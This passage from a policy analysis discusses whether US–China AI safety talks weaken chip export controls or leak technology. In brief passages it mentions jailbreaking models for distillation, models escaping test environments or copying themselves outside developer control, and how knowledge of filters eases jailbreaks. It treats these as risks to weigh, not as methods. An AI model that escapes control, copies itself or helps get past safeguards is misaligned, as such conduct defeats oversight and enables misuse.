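Supporters of engagement can answer that much of it takes little government staff time or money. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen Track 1.5 and Track II discussions since 2023, and wants many more. Universities, think tanks and their donors supply most of the people and pay most of the bills. Professors who attend to discuss loss of control would not otherwise spend that time on government work such as inspecting shipping containers.

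The usual reply is that such meetings achieve nothing unless officials listen. Some of the Chinese participants are well connected. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua have signed statements with Western scientists on red lines for AI, and Asia Society regards their network as the most likely source of working-level expertise for a government channel. But the participants have no authority to negotiate. If no American official reads a meeting's report or asks them what they learned, the meeting is useless to Washington, even though it took little diplomatic attention.

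Listening takes much less time than negotiating, though. Suppose two officials each spent three days on every meeting, to brief the American participants beforehand, attend in a private capacity if invited, and write up the results. At four meetings a year, about the rate of Thorbecke's dozen over nearly three years, that would be 24 working days, or about a tenth of one official's year. The actual time officials spend is not public, and if a few very senior officials read the results, their time would matter more than this average implies. Even several times the estimate would be time well spent if Washington learned from the meetings which Chinese experts to invite to the official dialogue, because the specialists from CAISI would then waste fewer days on the wrong people.

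## Whether talks weaken export controls

Even talks that take little of anyone's time could hurt the United States if Washington relaxed its chip export controls in exchange for them. Compute is the largest American advantage over China, so a race-to-win advocate has more reason to worry about weaker controls than about officials' time. The concern is linkage, which means making progress on one issue depend on concessions on another. Chinese diplomats tried something like this in Geneva, when they used a meeting about AI risk to complain about export controls.

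The simplest form of linkage is an explicit trade, known as "chips for safety". The United States would let China buy better chips, and China would promise stricter safety measures.

A delay caused by talks would be harder to see. An official might hold back a finished rule to avoid disrupting a summit, and Trump and Xi planned so many meetings for 2026 that the next one was never far off. Chinese companies were renting computing capacity abroad that year equal to about 12 times that of Huawei's Horinger data centre, so each month of delay in a rule cutting off that access would have let them do as much computing as Horinger can do in a year.

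Talks could also make the companies and allies whose help Washington needs unsure whether the controls will last. Dutch and Japanese makers of chipmaking tools and cloud companies in Malaysia lose business when they turn Chinese customers away. They will be less willing to turn them away if they expect the United States to drop the rules in its next deal with Beijing.

### The decisions since July 2025

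Most of Washington's easing of export controls did not come after May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue, and Washington issued new rules just before summits. Both facts count against the claim that AI talks weaken the controls.

| Date | Decision | Effect on controls | Official AI talks at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The administration lets Nvidia sell the H20 to China again | Eased | None |
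| September 2025 | The Commerce Department issues the Affiliates Rule | Tightened | None |
| November 2025 | The administration suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year | Eased | None |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the more powerful H200 | Eased | None |
| July 2026 | Senators put three chip bills into the annual defence bill | Would tighten | Agreed in May, not yet begun |
| September 2026 | American negotiators keep chip controls out of the AI session | No change | First session |
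| November 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Tightened | Three days before the Shenzhen summit |
| December 2026 | Leaders of both chambers agree to attach the three bills to the final defence bill | Would tighten | Shortly before the Miami summit |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall within the American limits on sales to China. The administration blocked it in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July, during negotiations over Chinese rare earths. Bessent said openly that the H20 had been a bargaining chip. The Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms, lasted only weeks. The White House suspended it in exchange for a pause in China's own export controls on rare earths, according to the risk-data company Kharon.

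On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that American companies could sell the H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers if the US government got 25% of the revenue. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) describes the H200 as nearly six times as powerful as the H20 and notes that Trump said he had discussed the arrangement with Xi. The administration approved limited exports in January but has not agreed to allow sales of the B30A, a more advanced design, according to the news site Domino Theory.

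Trade bargaining and lobbying led Washington to make each of these concessions while the two governments were holding no official talks on AI risk. Late in 2025 Nvidia also persuaded Congress, with White House backing, to drop the GAIN AI Act, a chip bill, from that year's defence package.

The government sent its clearest mixed message in the same period. Just before Trump's H200 announcement, the Justice Department arrested two businessmen over a smuggling ring that had allegedly shipped H200s and other chips to China. FDD reports that the federal prosecutor in Houston called the H200 "the building blocks of AI superiority". Within days, the government had described smuggling the chip as a danger to the country and announced that it would take a quarter of the proceeds from selling it.

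In September 2026 American negotiators had an obvious chance to relax chip controls in exchange for a safety agreement. Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, said the New York talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Stanciuc says Beijing has wanted to reopen these controls more consistently than anything else. Four days later China agreed to the incident channel anyway, without any public American concession on chips. This is better evidence against the fear that Washington would make such a trade than any promise from Bessent or Greer.

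### The November rule on rented chips

On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule on remote access. Suppliers now need a licence for any data centre in the world that serves Chinese companies above a certain amount of computing power (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, less than a thousandth of what Chinese companies were renting.

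Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. The rule also exempts recommendation systems, so a Chinese shopping app can keep renting chips to recommend products.

The same document repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The repeal changed little in practice, because the bureau had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that companies had since been unsure which parts of it still applied. By the New York session in September 2026, that uncertainty had lasted about 16 months.

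The new rule came into force on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that a deadline for a minerals deal was also close, so Washington was risking that deal as well as the AI dialogue.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and contrary to "common understandings" between the two sides (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry said they departed from the two presidents' consensus, and it threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). In these remarks, neither ministry identified an understanding that ruled out new chip restrictions. Opponents of talks can fairly object that warmer and vaguer summit statements make it easier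 for Beijing to claim that a later rule breaks them. This time the claim came too late to stop the rule, and Xi met Trump two days afterwards.

The controls may have harmed the talks more than the reverse. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, argued in May that a strategy that portrays Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes would make technical dialogue on safety harder, Domino Theory reports. Neither government has confirmed that the AI session due in November took place, which is consistent with his concern. But poor organisation would explain this equally well, since the governments had not announced a date for the session by the day after the rule appeared.

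### The Nvidia affair and the midterm elections

November 2026 was an unusual month for testing claims about chip policy. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Within days, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had admitted an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes Alice Huang as a suspected Chinese spy. Jensen Huang resigned the week before the rule came out.

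Jensen Huang was back as Nvidia's chief executive by 3 December, when he told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang 2026), he denies that he believed Megaspeed was diverting chips or that he ever gave Alice Huang confidential information. Senators of both parties were angry. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why "our government let him do that" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

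The affair and the election could explain the November rule by themselves. An administration that expected a hostile Congress in January had good reason to look tough on chips, regardless of the agenda in Shenzhen. Kimi K3 had also shown in July how much Chinese companies could do with the computing power they had. The rule therefore shows that an approaching AI summit doesn't always stop Washington from tightening controls, but it doesn't show what Washington would have done without these other pressures.

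The scandal probably affected the timing of the rule more than its content. The rule covers data centres worldwide, exports to five countries and chip factories' checks on their customers, and officials are very unlikely to have written it in a week.

### Why Megaspeed stayed off the blacklist

Megaspeed is the best example of the delay that opponents of talks fear. Curi and Caputo's sources say White House and intelligence officials had pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to act against the company since autumn 2025. In May 2026, before the Beijing summit, Lutnick received a memo on the problem from an effort overseen by Marco Rubio. Megaspeed was still not on the Commerce Department's blacklist in November. The sources say Lutnick had spent a year undoing other officials' efforts because he feared escalating the trade war.

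ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports a similar explanation from Trump, who suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China and added that he understood both sides. The delay lasted through the Beijing and Washington summits, which both covered AI. But it began about half a year before Trump and Xi agreed to an AI dialogue, and none of these accounts gives the dialogue as a reason for the delay.

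Nvidia's influence is another possible cause. Curi and Caputo cite a *New York Times* report that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, abruptly stopped an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened. The Commerce and Justice departments gave a different account in a joint statement, saying that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, requested sales records from Nvidia in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's sites the next month, before Justice took the lead in a criminal case. That would partly explain the lack of public action, although a criminal case does not normally prevent the government from blacklisting a company.

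Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear on 17 December. His testimony may settle whether the summits were connected to the delay.

Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue, was on the other side of this dispute. He said the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and Greer's office had all wanted to blacklist Megaspeed for months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Bessent Blames Lutnick for Not Blacklisting Nvidia Partner Megaspeed* (2026). *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes his explanation: "Commerce has the pen." He had reportedly confronted Lutnick about it in the White House Situation Room on 5 November, a few days before the affair became a public scandal, which suggests his complaint was more than a convenient response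 to the scandal.

Three days after Bessent's complaint about the pen, the bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the remote-access rule and directed the bureau to publish it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never before seen the bureau publish a rule it had not written. The Treasury, which runs the AI talks, therefore also helped write the year's most important new chip restriction.

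The administration's mixed messages gave companies reason to be unsure whom to believe. Mollman and Feldman report that Trump telephoned Jensen Huang twice during Huang's brief absence as Nvidia's chief executive, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the company's board about Huang's return. The mixed messages came from a quarrel inside the administration and its closeness to Nvidia, so cancelling the AI dialogue would not have made them clearer.

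### Three bills that would limit what a president can trade

Congress may soon make some of these trades illegal. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, for the first time backed stronger restrictions on chip sales, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes them:

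- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The bill also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips that companies ship abroad.
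- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and give allies 150 days to align their own rules. Negotiators softened it so that companies could still service restricted machines in China with American permission.

By 4 December Congress had not released the final text of the defence bill, and Trump would still have to sign it. The House has passed a separate bill that would extend export controls to remote access, and the Senate could take it up.

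The Senate's version has included the three measures since July, when Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Trump and Xi had agreed two months earlier to talk about AI, but senators went ahead with the measures. The Nvidia affair then widened support. By mid-November the Democratic leader in the House was backing the measures, and the Republican speaker apparently was too (MacCarthy 2026, *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*).

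The AI Overwatch Act would guard against trading chips for safety commitments more precisely than refusing to talk would. If it becomes law in December 2026, no president could offer Xi a Blackwell chip before about June 2028, in either AI talks or trade talks. A president could still offer H200 licences as a concession, but Congress could block them.

The bills would also help to show what Beijing wants from safety talks. Some sceptics believe that China attends them to get technology. That belief would be harder to defend if Chinese officials kept coming after Congress had barred the sale of the best chips to China. If they stopped, the sceptics would have been largely right, and the United States would have lost only a dialogue that Beijing was using to seek technology.

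### Who wants chips on the agenda

Many people who disagree about talks still think chips should be kept out of them. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) supports a dialogue but wants Washington to reject any deal that trades chips for safety commitments, as it did in 2024. He calls a grand bargain to relax the competition unrealistic and undesirable. McGuire, who favors tighter export controls to widen the American lead, also wants a dialogue limited to safety.

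A Brookings article by Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander argues that Washington should not use safety talks to pursue the aims of export controls, for instance by pressing China to stop releasing open-weight models, because Chinese officials would see that as an attempt to hold their companies back. The article borrows the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each government would adopt the tests and precautions it considered useful for its own reasons, without waiting for the other or asking for concessions in return. On this account, the 2024 nuclear statement worked the same way, because Biden and Xi each already wanted humans to control nuclear launches and their officials negotiated only when and where to announce it.

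In a dialogue of this kind, it is hard for either government to tie progress to export controls, because no step depends on a concession. The drawback is that the dialogue cannot get a government to do anything it doesn't already want to do.

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening export controls in return for a safety pact, Domino Theory reports. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and argues that since they failed to stop China from building powerful AI, Americans shouldn't treat them as untouchable. But Beijing has little reason to make concessions unless the controls are hurting China, and if they hurt enough for it to accept real limits on its models, removing them would also help those models a lot. The trade could still make sense if Chinese leaders overvalued the chips, or if Washington delivered them in instalments while inspectors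 checked that China was keeping its side, though nobody has yet shown that inspectors could do that.

MacCarthy and Schonander go further than Mallaby on export controls. MacCarthy calls them "a policy of the past". In his view, the Chinese government no longer wants American chips in its AI industry, because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. It would rather put up with weaker Huawei chips for a while than depend on the United States permanently. He thinks export controls therefore merely help Beijing push its companies towards Chinese suppliers.

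Some of the evidence supports this. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which wants tighter controls, reported in December 2025 that Chinese authorities planned to limit purchases of some of the chips Trump had just approved for export. A year later, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China.

But Chinese companies evidently still want American chips, even though their government would rather they did without them. They smuggle the chips, rent them by the hundred thousand, and in a single quarter bought $2.4 billion worth of Nvidia's less advanced ones, according to Faisal. The Chinese government also protested when the Commerce Department restricted the rentals. Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the controls began, so it would probably keep pursuing self-sufficiency without the controls. Huawei's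 output is still tiny beside Nvidia's, so the controls deny China chips it cannot yet make in quantity.

If MacCarthy and Schonander are right about the controls, weakening them through talks would do the United States little harm. But even they want chips discussed elsewhere, because an argument about export policy could take over a meeting meant to cover testing methods. The Geneva talks are a good example of this risk.

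### Trade talks, AI talks and the people who run both

So far the danger to export controls has come from trade talks. China can threaten to withhold rare earths, which American factories need now, and in 2025 the United States gave up the Affiliates Rule to keep its supply. China has no comparable threat in the AI dialogue. It could refuse to report an accident or compare tests, but the United States was already doing without both.

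Having the same officials conduct both the AI and trade talks poses a more plausible risk to export controls. Bessent, Greer, He Lifeng and Li Chenggang can discuss tariffs, rare earths and AI in one afternoon. Even if Greer excludes chips from the AI agenda, the same officials can bring them up under trade. An eager president might also accept a weaker chip rule in a package whose main appeal was AI guardrails. The Geneva arrangement made such bargaining harder because it used separate officials and a separate meeting.

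Having Treasury Secretary Bessent in charge of the AI dialogue, the trade truce and a large part of chip policy seems to have helped export controls in 2026, because he wanted them tighter than Lutnick did. But that protection depends on his views, and another treasury secretary might be more willing to trade one of these off against another. A separate leader for the AI dialogue would reduce that risk, but would take more of officials' time.

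Bessent's own resolve will be tested early in 2027. The trade truce expires on 10 January. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the new threshold have until 17 February, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. If Beijing wants something in return for extending the truce again, the United States could easily grant generous licences, and outsiders would find that concession hard to notice.

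## Whether sharing safety research leaks technology

Export controls can stop chip shipments, but they do less to stop experts from sharing knowledge with colleagues. Opponents of talks worry about technology leakage, in which contact meant to make AI safer passes on knowledge that helps China build more capable AI. Senator Blumenthal went further, telling Semafor that he expected outright theft.

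An American expert might unintentionally reveal valuable technology while discussing safety, because many ways of making a model safer also make it more useful. A careful agenda can prevent such disclosures, but it won't stop a Chinese intelligence officer from using a meeting to copy files from a laptop or befriend a talkative engineer.

### How safety research can make models stronger

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of outputs from an AI system and the developer trains the system to produce the kind they prefer. The researchers wanted a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down, which is a safety problem. But the method also turned language models that only continued a text into assistants that follow instructions, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT. *Topics for track IIs*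 (Guest and Williams, 2024) uses this example to explain why a government might not want to share safety techniques with a rival, since a country that can steer its models better can also steer them towards hacking.

Safety tests can also help developers. Someone checking whether a model could assist an attacker has to get the best possible performance out of it, or they may miss a dangerous ability. Specialists call this elicitation, and the techniques work for anyone. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Some developers now build that instruction into their products.

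A conversation can also reveal how good a country's AI is without revealing how to build it. Guest and Williams call this unintended capabilities disclosure. If the Americans at a meeting kept returning to the danger of AI-designed pathogens, their Chinese counterparts might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that an unreleased American model was good at biology. They might then put more effort into biology, or learn where American defences are weak.

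The harm from a leak depends on when China would have learned the same thing anyway. If an American laboratory plans to publish a method in three months, revealing it today gives it to Chinese developers three months early. Their models advance by much less than three months, because one method is a small part of a model. Revealing something the laboratory would have kept secret for two years does more damage. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can no longer leak in its basic form, because Chinese developers have used it for years.

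### Which research areas leak most

Bucknall and 21 other researchers rated how risky it would be for rival countries to cooperate on four areas of technical work. Verification covers ways to check claims about AI, such as how much compute a developer used for training. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure includes shared software and computers for safety research. Evaluations are tests of what models can do and how safely they behave.

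| Area | Advances everyone's AI | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

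Someone who wants the United States to win should care most about whether an exchange helps China catch up. An advance that both countries receive leaves the gap between them roughly unchanged. By that standard, protocols and verification are the best areas for exchange. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. The two sides can limit verification to claims they agree in advance to check, much as the Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over each other's territory using only approved cameras and sensors.

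Verification still has risks. An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may notice how its owner protects it. A country that helps design a checking system could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Shared infrastructure is harder to control because the same computers can run safety experiments or train a better model, though a partner using the same machines is more likely to notice if they are used for training. Evaluations carry the greatest risk of exposing secrets. For example, testers estimating how much damage an AI hacker could do to a power grid may need to know how the grid works and where it is vulnerable.

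No rating in the table is higher than moderate, but this shouldn't reassure a sceptic much. The ratings are the researchers' judgements from April 2025, a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They also leave out interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and most methods of training models to be controllable, which are among the subjects most likely to improve a model. Several of the researchers, including Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, support cooperation, although they didn't try to measure its benefits.

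*Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examined where the two countries already agree rather than what might leak. An earlier version, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025), compared more than 40 policy documents from the two countries' governments and companies. It recommended that the governments discuss how to test models for dangerous capabilities and how to keep such models from non-state actors. It left newer approaches to safety to unofficial (Track II) meetings, and suggested that governments and companies work on technical standards for reliability and for testing models against deliberate attack. Some of the agreement it found may have been out of date immediately, because it was published on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's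 executive order on AI.

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, published a newer ranking in September 2026. He asked seven former US officials with experience of talks with China, and six people involved in Track II meetings or AI safety, to score 12 topics by value and by the chance of progress. Chemical, biological and nuclear threats from AI and biosecurity controls on models both scored near the top when he combined the two measures. The sample is tiny and comes mostly from Kimmel's own contacts. Still, the results suggest that some of the subjects most worth discussing are among those where a detailed conversation would reveal the most.

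### What the United States told rivals about nuclear locks

The American government faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s it began fitting some of them with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code. It had good reason to want Soviet weapons locked too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described the locks in a public speech in December 1962, and the United States also shared basic designs with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues note that early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away secrets about the weapons.

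Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, compares this episode with three later ones. The United States withheld more complex safety and security technology from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan between 1998 and 2003, but shared it with Russia between 1994 and 2007. Fear of helping another country's nuclear programme explains part of the difference, but Ding puts more weight on the technology itself. An engineer can copy a simple lock from a description, but a complex device works as part of the weapon, so specialists have to pass on practical knowledge that drawings don't contain. In the process, they can easily reveal how the weapon works. They are more willing to share this knowledge once they have worked together long enough to trust each other.

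American and Chinese nuclear laboratories started to build that kind of relationship in the mid-1990s, with exchanges on subjects such as guarding nuclear material. The exchanges ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. This history partly supports both sides of the present argument. Chinese espionage was a serious concern, but the best-known theft in the committee's report, of data about the W88 warhead, had probably happened before the exchanges began.

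The case of the early locks suggests that sharing simple rules and procedures is fairly safe, because people can explain them without describing how a laboratory trains its models. The case is less reassuring about training methods. A lock makes a bomb harder to set off without making the explosion bigger, but a better way to control a model may also make the model more capable.

### How technology reaches China without talks

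On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused foreign groups based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* reports that, in a memo to federal agencies, he said the groups use networks of proxy accounts to hide who the customer is and jailbreak models, which means tricking them into ignoring their restrictions. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of creating 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using them for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

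An expert asking one question a minute, eight hours a day, would need about 140 working years to ask 16 million questions. An engineer at a meeting could describe part of Anthropic's training recipe, which Claude's answers don't contain, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But distillation transfers ability directly, so no one in China has to understand how the Americans achieved it.

Kratsios acknowledged that distilled copies of American models fall short of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. ASIS International quotes him as saying that the copiers can also "deliberately strip security protocols" from them. If he is right, distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, whereas a discussion limited to safeguards would transfer little of the model's abilities.

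PBS (2026) reported that the administration had promised to help American companies identify the culprits. The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill to publicly list those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. A research centre at Fudan University attributes the memo to American unease about Chinese progress, especially in open-source models. American companies do have a commercial interest in accusing their competitors, but the House committee on China also judged it highly likely, in April 2025, that DeepSeek had used distillation to copy American models.

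People also steal technology in more traditional ways. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage. While employed at Google and secretly working with Chinese companies, he had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and the systems that link them into supercomputers. He did not need a diplomatic meeting to get the files. Smuggled chips, by contrast, give Chinese companies more compute but little new knowledge.

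Hiring can transfer practical knowledge that never appears in a paper. Wu Yonghui left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent. People who change jobs remember which experiments failed, even if they take no documents with them. A visitor would be unlikely to learn as much in two days of official talks.

American researchers also often publish with Chinese ones. Bucknall and colleagues found that China had been the most common foreign partner on American AI safety papers since 2017, though most of those papers had no foreign authors. Knowledge has moved in both directions. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing published a design for very deep neural networks that developers around the world adopted. The House committee on China objects to some of this collaboration. In 2025 it identified about 1,400 papers, published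 over two years, with both Pentagon funding and Chinese partners, and found that more than half had links to China's defence research.

No published estimate shows how many months of the American lead have been lost through each of these routes, so nobody can rank them exactly. But distillation, hiring and publication happen every day and involve thousands of people, while official talks have occupied a few dozen people for a few days. Talks of that size are very unlikely to account for much of the total loss.

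Delegates still need to be careful at meetings, because an expert from a frontier laboratory could reveal something that Chinese companies can't get by distilling a public model. Guest and Williams set aside the risk that attending a meeting makes people easier to spy on, so their list of safe topics doesn't answer Blumenthal. American delegates could reduce that risk with ordinary precautions, such as leaving their usual phones and laptops at home, bringing only material that their government has cleared, and reporting any later approaches.

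An agreement not to steal would probably help less. In 2015 Xi promised that China's government would not hack to steal trade secrets for its companies' benefit or knowingly support such theft, and the United States made the same promise. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither government trusted the other to judge what a hacker had intended. Blumenthal is right to expect Chinese spying to continue during a dialogue, but it is harder to tell whether the dialogue would add to it.

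### Exchanges that give little away

An incident alert can reveal almost no technology. Beijing needs to know that an American model has escaped its test environment, which systems it might be attacking and whom to call, but not how its developer trained it. The alert would reveal that the model was capable of the attack, but OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the same thing about their own models after the break-ins in July 2026. An alert becomes risky if it describes an unrepaired flaw that the model exploited, because the recipient could exploit it too. The sender can leave out the details until someone has fixed the flaw.

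Risk thresholds are also fairly safe to discuss. These are the levels of ability at which a company promises stronger precautions, such as when a model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. Leading American companies publish theirs, and a Chinese state think tank has published safety commitments that 17 companies signed. A Chinese developer would gain little from hearing about the American thresholds in a discussion. The risk comes from revealing that an unreleased model has crossed one. Guest and Williams warn that even a sudden increase in a company's precautions could reveal this.

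The two sides could also compare how they organise testing, including how independent the testers should be, how much access they need, and who can stop a release. Singer suggests discussing how best to organise red teams, the specialists who try to make a model misbehave. Most of this information is already public, and knowing how to test a model honestly doesn't make it more capable.

### Exchanges that give a lot away

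Test questions about biology and hacking are riskier to share. A set of hard questions about growing a dangerous virus, with correct answers, is partly a set of instructions. A Chinese developer could also train a model on the questions, which would teach it the subject and ruin the test. CAISI's private programming test was useful partly because DeepSeek couldn't prepare for it. If CAISI shared its private questions, the American government could lose one of its better ways of measuring America's lead over China.

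Singer says neither side should use the talks to share the specialised knowledge that developers put into models in fields such as biology, or to explain how its testers try to get models to disclose sensitive data. He also wants the US government to consult frontier developers, because they know which remarks would reveal something valuable. He acknowledges that the companies have their own interests and might call something secret because it is embarrassing.

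The two countries could instead write their own questions and compare general methods. Singer points out that Shanghai AI Lab has already developed tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found its results similar to his company's. Chinese testers therefore don't need American questions to start work. Early designs also exist for secure computing systems that let one party run a test without seeing the other's private data, but governments would need a lot of confidence in such a system before trusting it with questions about weapons.

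Details of how a laboratory protects its models are equally sensitive. If a thief copied a model's parameters, a Chinese company could run the model without training it. Experts can discuss general security standards, but a description of a particular laboratory's defences would help a thief get past them.

Direct access to a frontier model may be the riskiest exchange. A tester who can use a model but not download it still receives its answers, which can be used for distillation. With Mythos, the tester could also search for flaws in American software. Semafor, citing *The New York Times*, reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had refused to give a Chinese think tank access to the model. Anthropic had good reason to refuse as far as leakage was concerned. It couldn't have known who else would use the think tank's account, and many American organisations were still repairing the flaws that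 Mythos had made easier to find.

The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that Chinese officials feared someone could use Mythos as a weapon against China, and questioned why Anthropic denied them access for normal purposes. The two complaints are related because a country that can't use the best tool for finding flaws may repair its own systems more slowly. American experts could meet part of this need by sharing repairs for widely used open-source software. The former officials in Kimmel's poll gave only nuclear risk and the use of new models for such repairs a better than even chance of progress. Publishing a repair shows attackers where the flaw was, but it doesn't give anyone access to Mythos.

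A month after Semafor's report, Anthropic could no longer decide alone who had access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 12 June, Lutnick imposed export controls that covered foreign users everywhere and led Anthropic to suspend both models, Curi and Caputo reported. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026).

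Officials may have acted partly because they feared that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos. AInauten's *China may have accessed Mythos* (2026), which summarises a Semafor report, says that nobody has confirmed this and that Sacks publicly cited a warning about jailbreaking instead. If the report is right, the group got access without permission even though Anthropic turned away an institute that had openly asked for it.

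### Disputed exchanges

Methods for testing models are riskier to share than advice on organising a red team, which is mostly harmless to discuss, but less risky than the elicitation tricks that Singer would withhold. Guest and Williams would decide which methods to share based on what a test looks for. They are wary of sharing methods for finding offensive abilities, such as knowledge of how to build a bioweapon. They are more willing to share methods for finding evasive abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself to a computer outside its developer's control, because a rival would have trouble turning a model's disobedience into a weapon. But they admit that some of these tests could help developers build better agents, because a model that can copy itself without help is also good at other long tasks.

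Safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests are another borderline case. They don't make a model more intelligent, and much of the basic research is public. A Chinese company that adopted better filters would make its online services safer, although users of an open-weight model could remove them. The main danger is to American models, because anyone who knows exactly how Anthropic's filters work, for example, will find it easier to jailbreak Claude. Kratsios listed jailbreaking among the methods of the distillation campaigns. Guest and Williams also object that a method for blocking harmful content could serve censorship, since Chinese law requires AI to uphold "core socialist values".

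Researchers already publish a lot of interpretability work. It could help Chinese developers detect a model that conceals its aims, but it can also help them understand why a model fails and how to improve it. Guest and Williams note that safety-motivated work in this field seems to have contributed to models that can handle longer texts. That is a gain in capability, but it came from published research available to everyone. Sharing an unpublished method that a laboratory uses on its best models would be riskier than discussing a published paper.

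The disagreement is deepest over training methods that make models more controllable. Guest and Williams think some subjects are fairly safe:

- preventing accidents when several AI systems interact
- discouraging models from acquiring money or influence they don't need
- detecting when a model is behaving abnormally

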